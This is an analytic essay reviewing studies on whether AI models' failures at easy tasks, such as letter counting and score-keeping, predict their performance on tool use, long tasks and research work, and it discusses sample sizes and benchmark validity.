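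In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to linking a brittle task with practical work. They asked models to keep a running score. For example, Leo starts with 15 points, Carol gives him 2, and he then loses 2 and 3, which leaves 12. In the main version, a model had to reply with only the final number and had almost no room to write down its working. The researchers compared 18 models' results on this task with the same models' scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models operate software tools. They used Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

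| Test | Average accuracy | Agreement with tool use (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Running score, number only | 31.7% | 0.45 |
| Running score, written steps | 88.0% | 0.63 |
| One-step arithmetic | 84.9% | 0.72 |

Models that were better at keeping score were also better at using tools, but the score-keeping test was not clearly a better predictor of tool use than a single sum. The differences between the three tau values could all be due to chance. Hou and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, which probably explains much of the agreement between score-keeping and tool use.

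The version that asked for answers without working also penalised models that tended to explain themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0 out of 60 because it kept starting an explanation and running out of space before it answered. With enough space, it got all 60 right. Four models lost most of their answers this way, so their scores are almost no evidence of whether they could keep track of points.

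*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports an experiment better suited to this question. The researchers predicted whether an AI agent would complete a task from the model's benchmark score and several features of the task, such as the number of tools involved. Adding measures from small diagnostic tests did not reliably improve predictions for models left out of the fit. However, with only six models, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

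### GPT-5.5 in a chat and in a network

GPT-5.5 shows the strongest contrast between easy and hard tasks within a single model. In late April 2026, it miscounted the r's in "cranberry" for TechRadar's journalist and told him to walk to the car wash. In May, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a 30% completion rate would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

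This shows that a model that miscounts the letters in a short word can still carry out a long and exacting task. It is much weaker evidence of how often such models succeed, because with ten runs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

The settings were also very different. In the chat, the model gave one answer, and nobody knows how much it reasoned first. In the network attack, it could use tools, see the result of each command and try something else when a command failed. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) shows how much reasoning alone can matter for letter counting. Six models got 80.3% of 3,000 answers right with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high, and no model did worse on any question with reasoning on. A fair comparison would give GPT-5.5 the same reasoning and tools for "cranberry" as it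 had in the network attack, and it would then very probably get the count right.

Similarly, a model can solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems and still do much worse at simple games. The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched this set of problems in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. In the same month, Astra scored only 62.7% on the ARC games in the Standard harness.

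### Unevenness in longer work

None of this means that models' work is free of strange failures. METR also calculates an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve of this form, where t is how long a person would take and h is the 50% horizon:

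P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

The two horizons imply a β of about 0.41. On this curve, the model would fail about 8% of tasks that take a person four minutes, yet complete about a third of tasks that take 16 hours. The estimates are rough, but a curve this flat means the time a person needs is a poor guide to which tasks the model will fail.

Any worker, human or machine, would show some gap between the horizons, because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. The figures also don't show whether the model fails every 27-minute task one time in five or always fails the same fifth of them. Trying again would help in the first case, but in the second the model has gaps in ability of the kind that brittle failures suggest.

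The gap between the horizons may also matter less over time. AISI reported in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours and 49 minutes in a little over a year.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, looked directly for errors on easy questions. The study tested several families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But users could not count on even the larger models to answer the easiest questions correctly. The larger models were also less likely than earlier models to decline to answer, and they gave more plausible wrong answers, which people often failed to notice.

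Later results suggest that models have improved on some easy tasks. High reasoning removed nearly all the letter-counting errors, leaving 20 wrong answers in 3,000. But on the easy version of the hidden-token test with pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for people, and its results varied widely across three identical runs.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, argue that the predictability of errors matters more to an employer than their number. If a system always fails at the same kind of task, people can check that kind or do it themselves, but if its failures are unpredictable, someone has to review everything. The researchers propose estimating a system's level on 18 abilities, such as working memory, and comparing these with what 410 employees said their jobs require.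 They recommend using the method to choose which tasks to try out, not to replace the trials. So far they have checked it on simulated systems with known abilities, so nobody yet knows how well such profiles predict results at work.

Performance can also be uneven within a single project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers judging the results may have had firm ideas about what a good answer looked like. Still, in these projects, doing all the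 engineering was not enough to produce research that specialists would accept.

### Shared cause or resemblance

These failures on work tasks look like brittle failures because the system does something hard but falls short on something that seems more basic. To show that the two kinds of failure have the same cause, researchers would have to find a change that affects both.

Models count letters better when they have more room to reason. The research agents could already work in steps and run code, which their engineering work required. Their research failures therefore probably had a different cause from the letter-counting errors a model makes in a quick chat.

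The usual explanation for weak research judgement is that developers can't easily train a skill that is hard to check automatically. That can't explain the letter-counting failures, since those answers are very easy to check. Judging research is also hard for people, so the agents' failure doesn't meet the definition of a brittle failure.

A shared cause is more plausible for the car-wash question. Models got it wrong because they neglected an unstated requirement, and research projects have many of those. An agent might, for example, run a technically correct experiment that doesn't answer the research question. This analogy is untested. It would gain support if models that do better on many new questions like the car-wash one also produce more acceptable research than other models of equal general ability.

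The failures Zhou reports probably have several causes. Solving anagrams requires knowing a word's letters, so models may fail at it for the same reason they miscount letters, but a wrong answer about geography is more likely to come from poor recall. For METR's tasks, researchers would have to read the records of failed runs, because time horizons alone don't show whether a model lost track of a detail or lacked a skill.

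### Whether benchmarks overstate general ability

All these comparisons assume that benchmarks measure general ability reasonably well, which James Fodor disputes. He argues that because developers compete on benchmarks, models learn the style of the questions and sometimes the questions themselves. He compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting anything else. In one of his examples, GPT-4 answered 65% of physics questions correctly on a fixed public set but only 26% on newly generated ones.

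Fodor also objects that benchmark designers rarely show that their scores correlate with performance on real tasks. A question that requires insight from a person may not require it from a machine. FrontierMath problems, for instance, require a final answer, so a high score doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it was sound. He thinks testing models on slightly altered versions of familiar problems reveals more than total scores do. When researchers added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview's fell by 17.

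Some of this evidence is dated because it comes from GPT-4 and o1-preview, which are old models. Practice on known questions also cannot explain the discovery of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, since nobody had found one before. The link between Epoch's index and METR's time horizons meets the demand for practical relevance only partly, because METR's tasks are themselves a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Mistakes caused by irrelevant information may reflect performance rather than competence.

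His main point holds up better. Astra solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 3% of the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it. Open problems are harder, since no mathematician has solved them, so the difference doesn't prove that the benchmark exaggerates Astra's ability. But someone who saw only the benchmark score could easily expect too much. The rejected research projects also support his point, because nobody could have predicted the rejections from the agents' engineering skills.

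If Fodor is right, the partial correlation also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose practice inflates some models' benchmark scores but not their scores on a brittle task that developers ignored, such as letter counting. The brittle task would then measure part of the true ability that the benchmarks miss, so it would help predict performance on consequential work even if letter counting and that work had nothing specific in common. A positive partial correlation could mean either that brittle failures reveal a limit or just that the general score is a poor measure of ability.

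### The missing study

None of the studies described here combines a brittle task, a good measure of general ability and an outcome people care about across enough models to give a clear answer. Hou and colleagues measure performance on a brittle task and an outcome fairly close to real work, but they do not control for general ability. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* includes all three in some form but covers only six models.

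The sample size is the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of size r, a study needs roughly

n = 4 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

models, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That is about 30 models for a strong link of 0.5 and about 86 for a moderate one of 0.3. The real number would be higher, because models from the same family are not independent. *CogBattery*'s 54 models came from only 23 families.

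Dai and Fan measured how far 205 models can count, which would be enough data on brittle failures for such a study. Measuring performance on work would be much more expensive, because every model would need the same harness, the same budget and a set of real assignments, with results judged by people who would use them. Testers would have to ask new, unpublished brittle questions, both with and without the reasoning and tools that the models have at work. They could then use today's models to fit a prediction of work performance from brittle failures and check it on the next generation, much as Ho and colleagues checked their own prediction on models they had held back.
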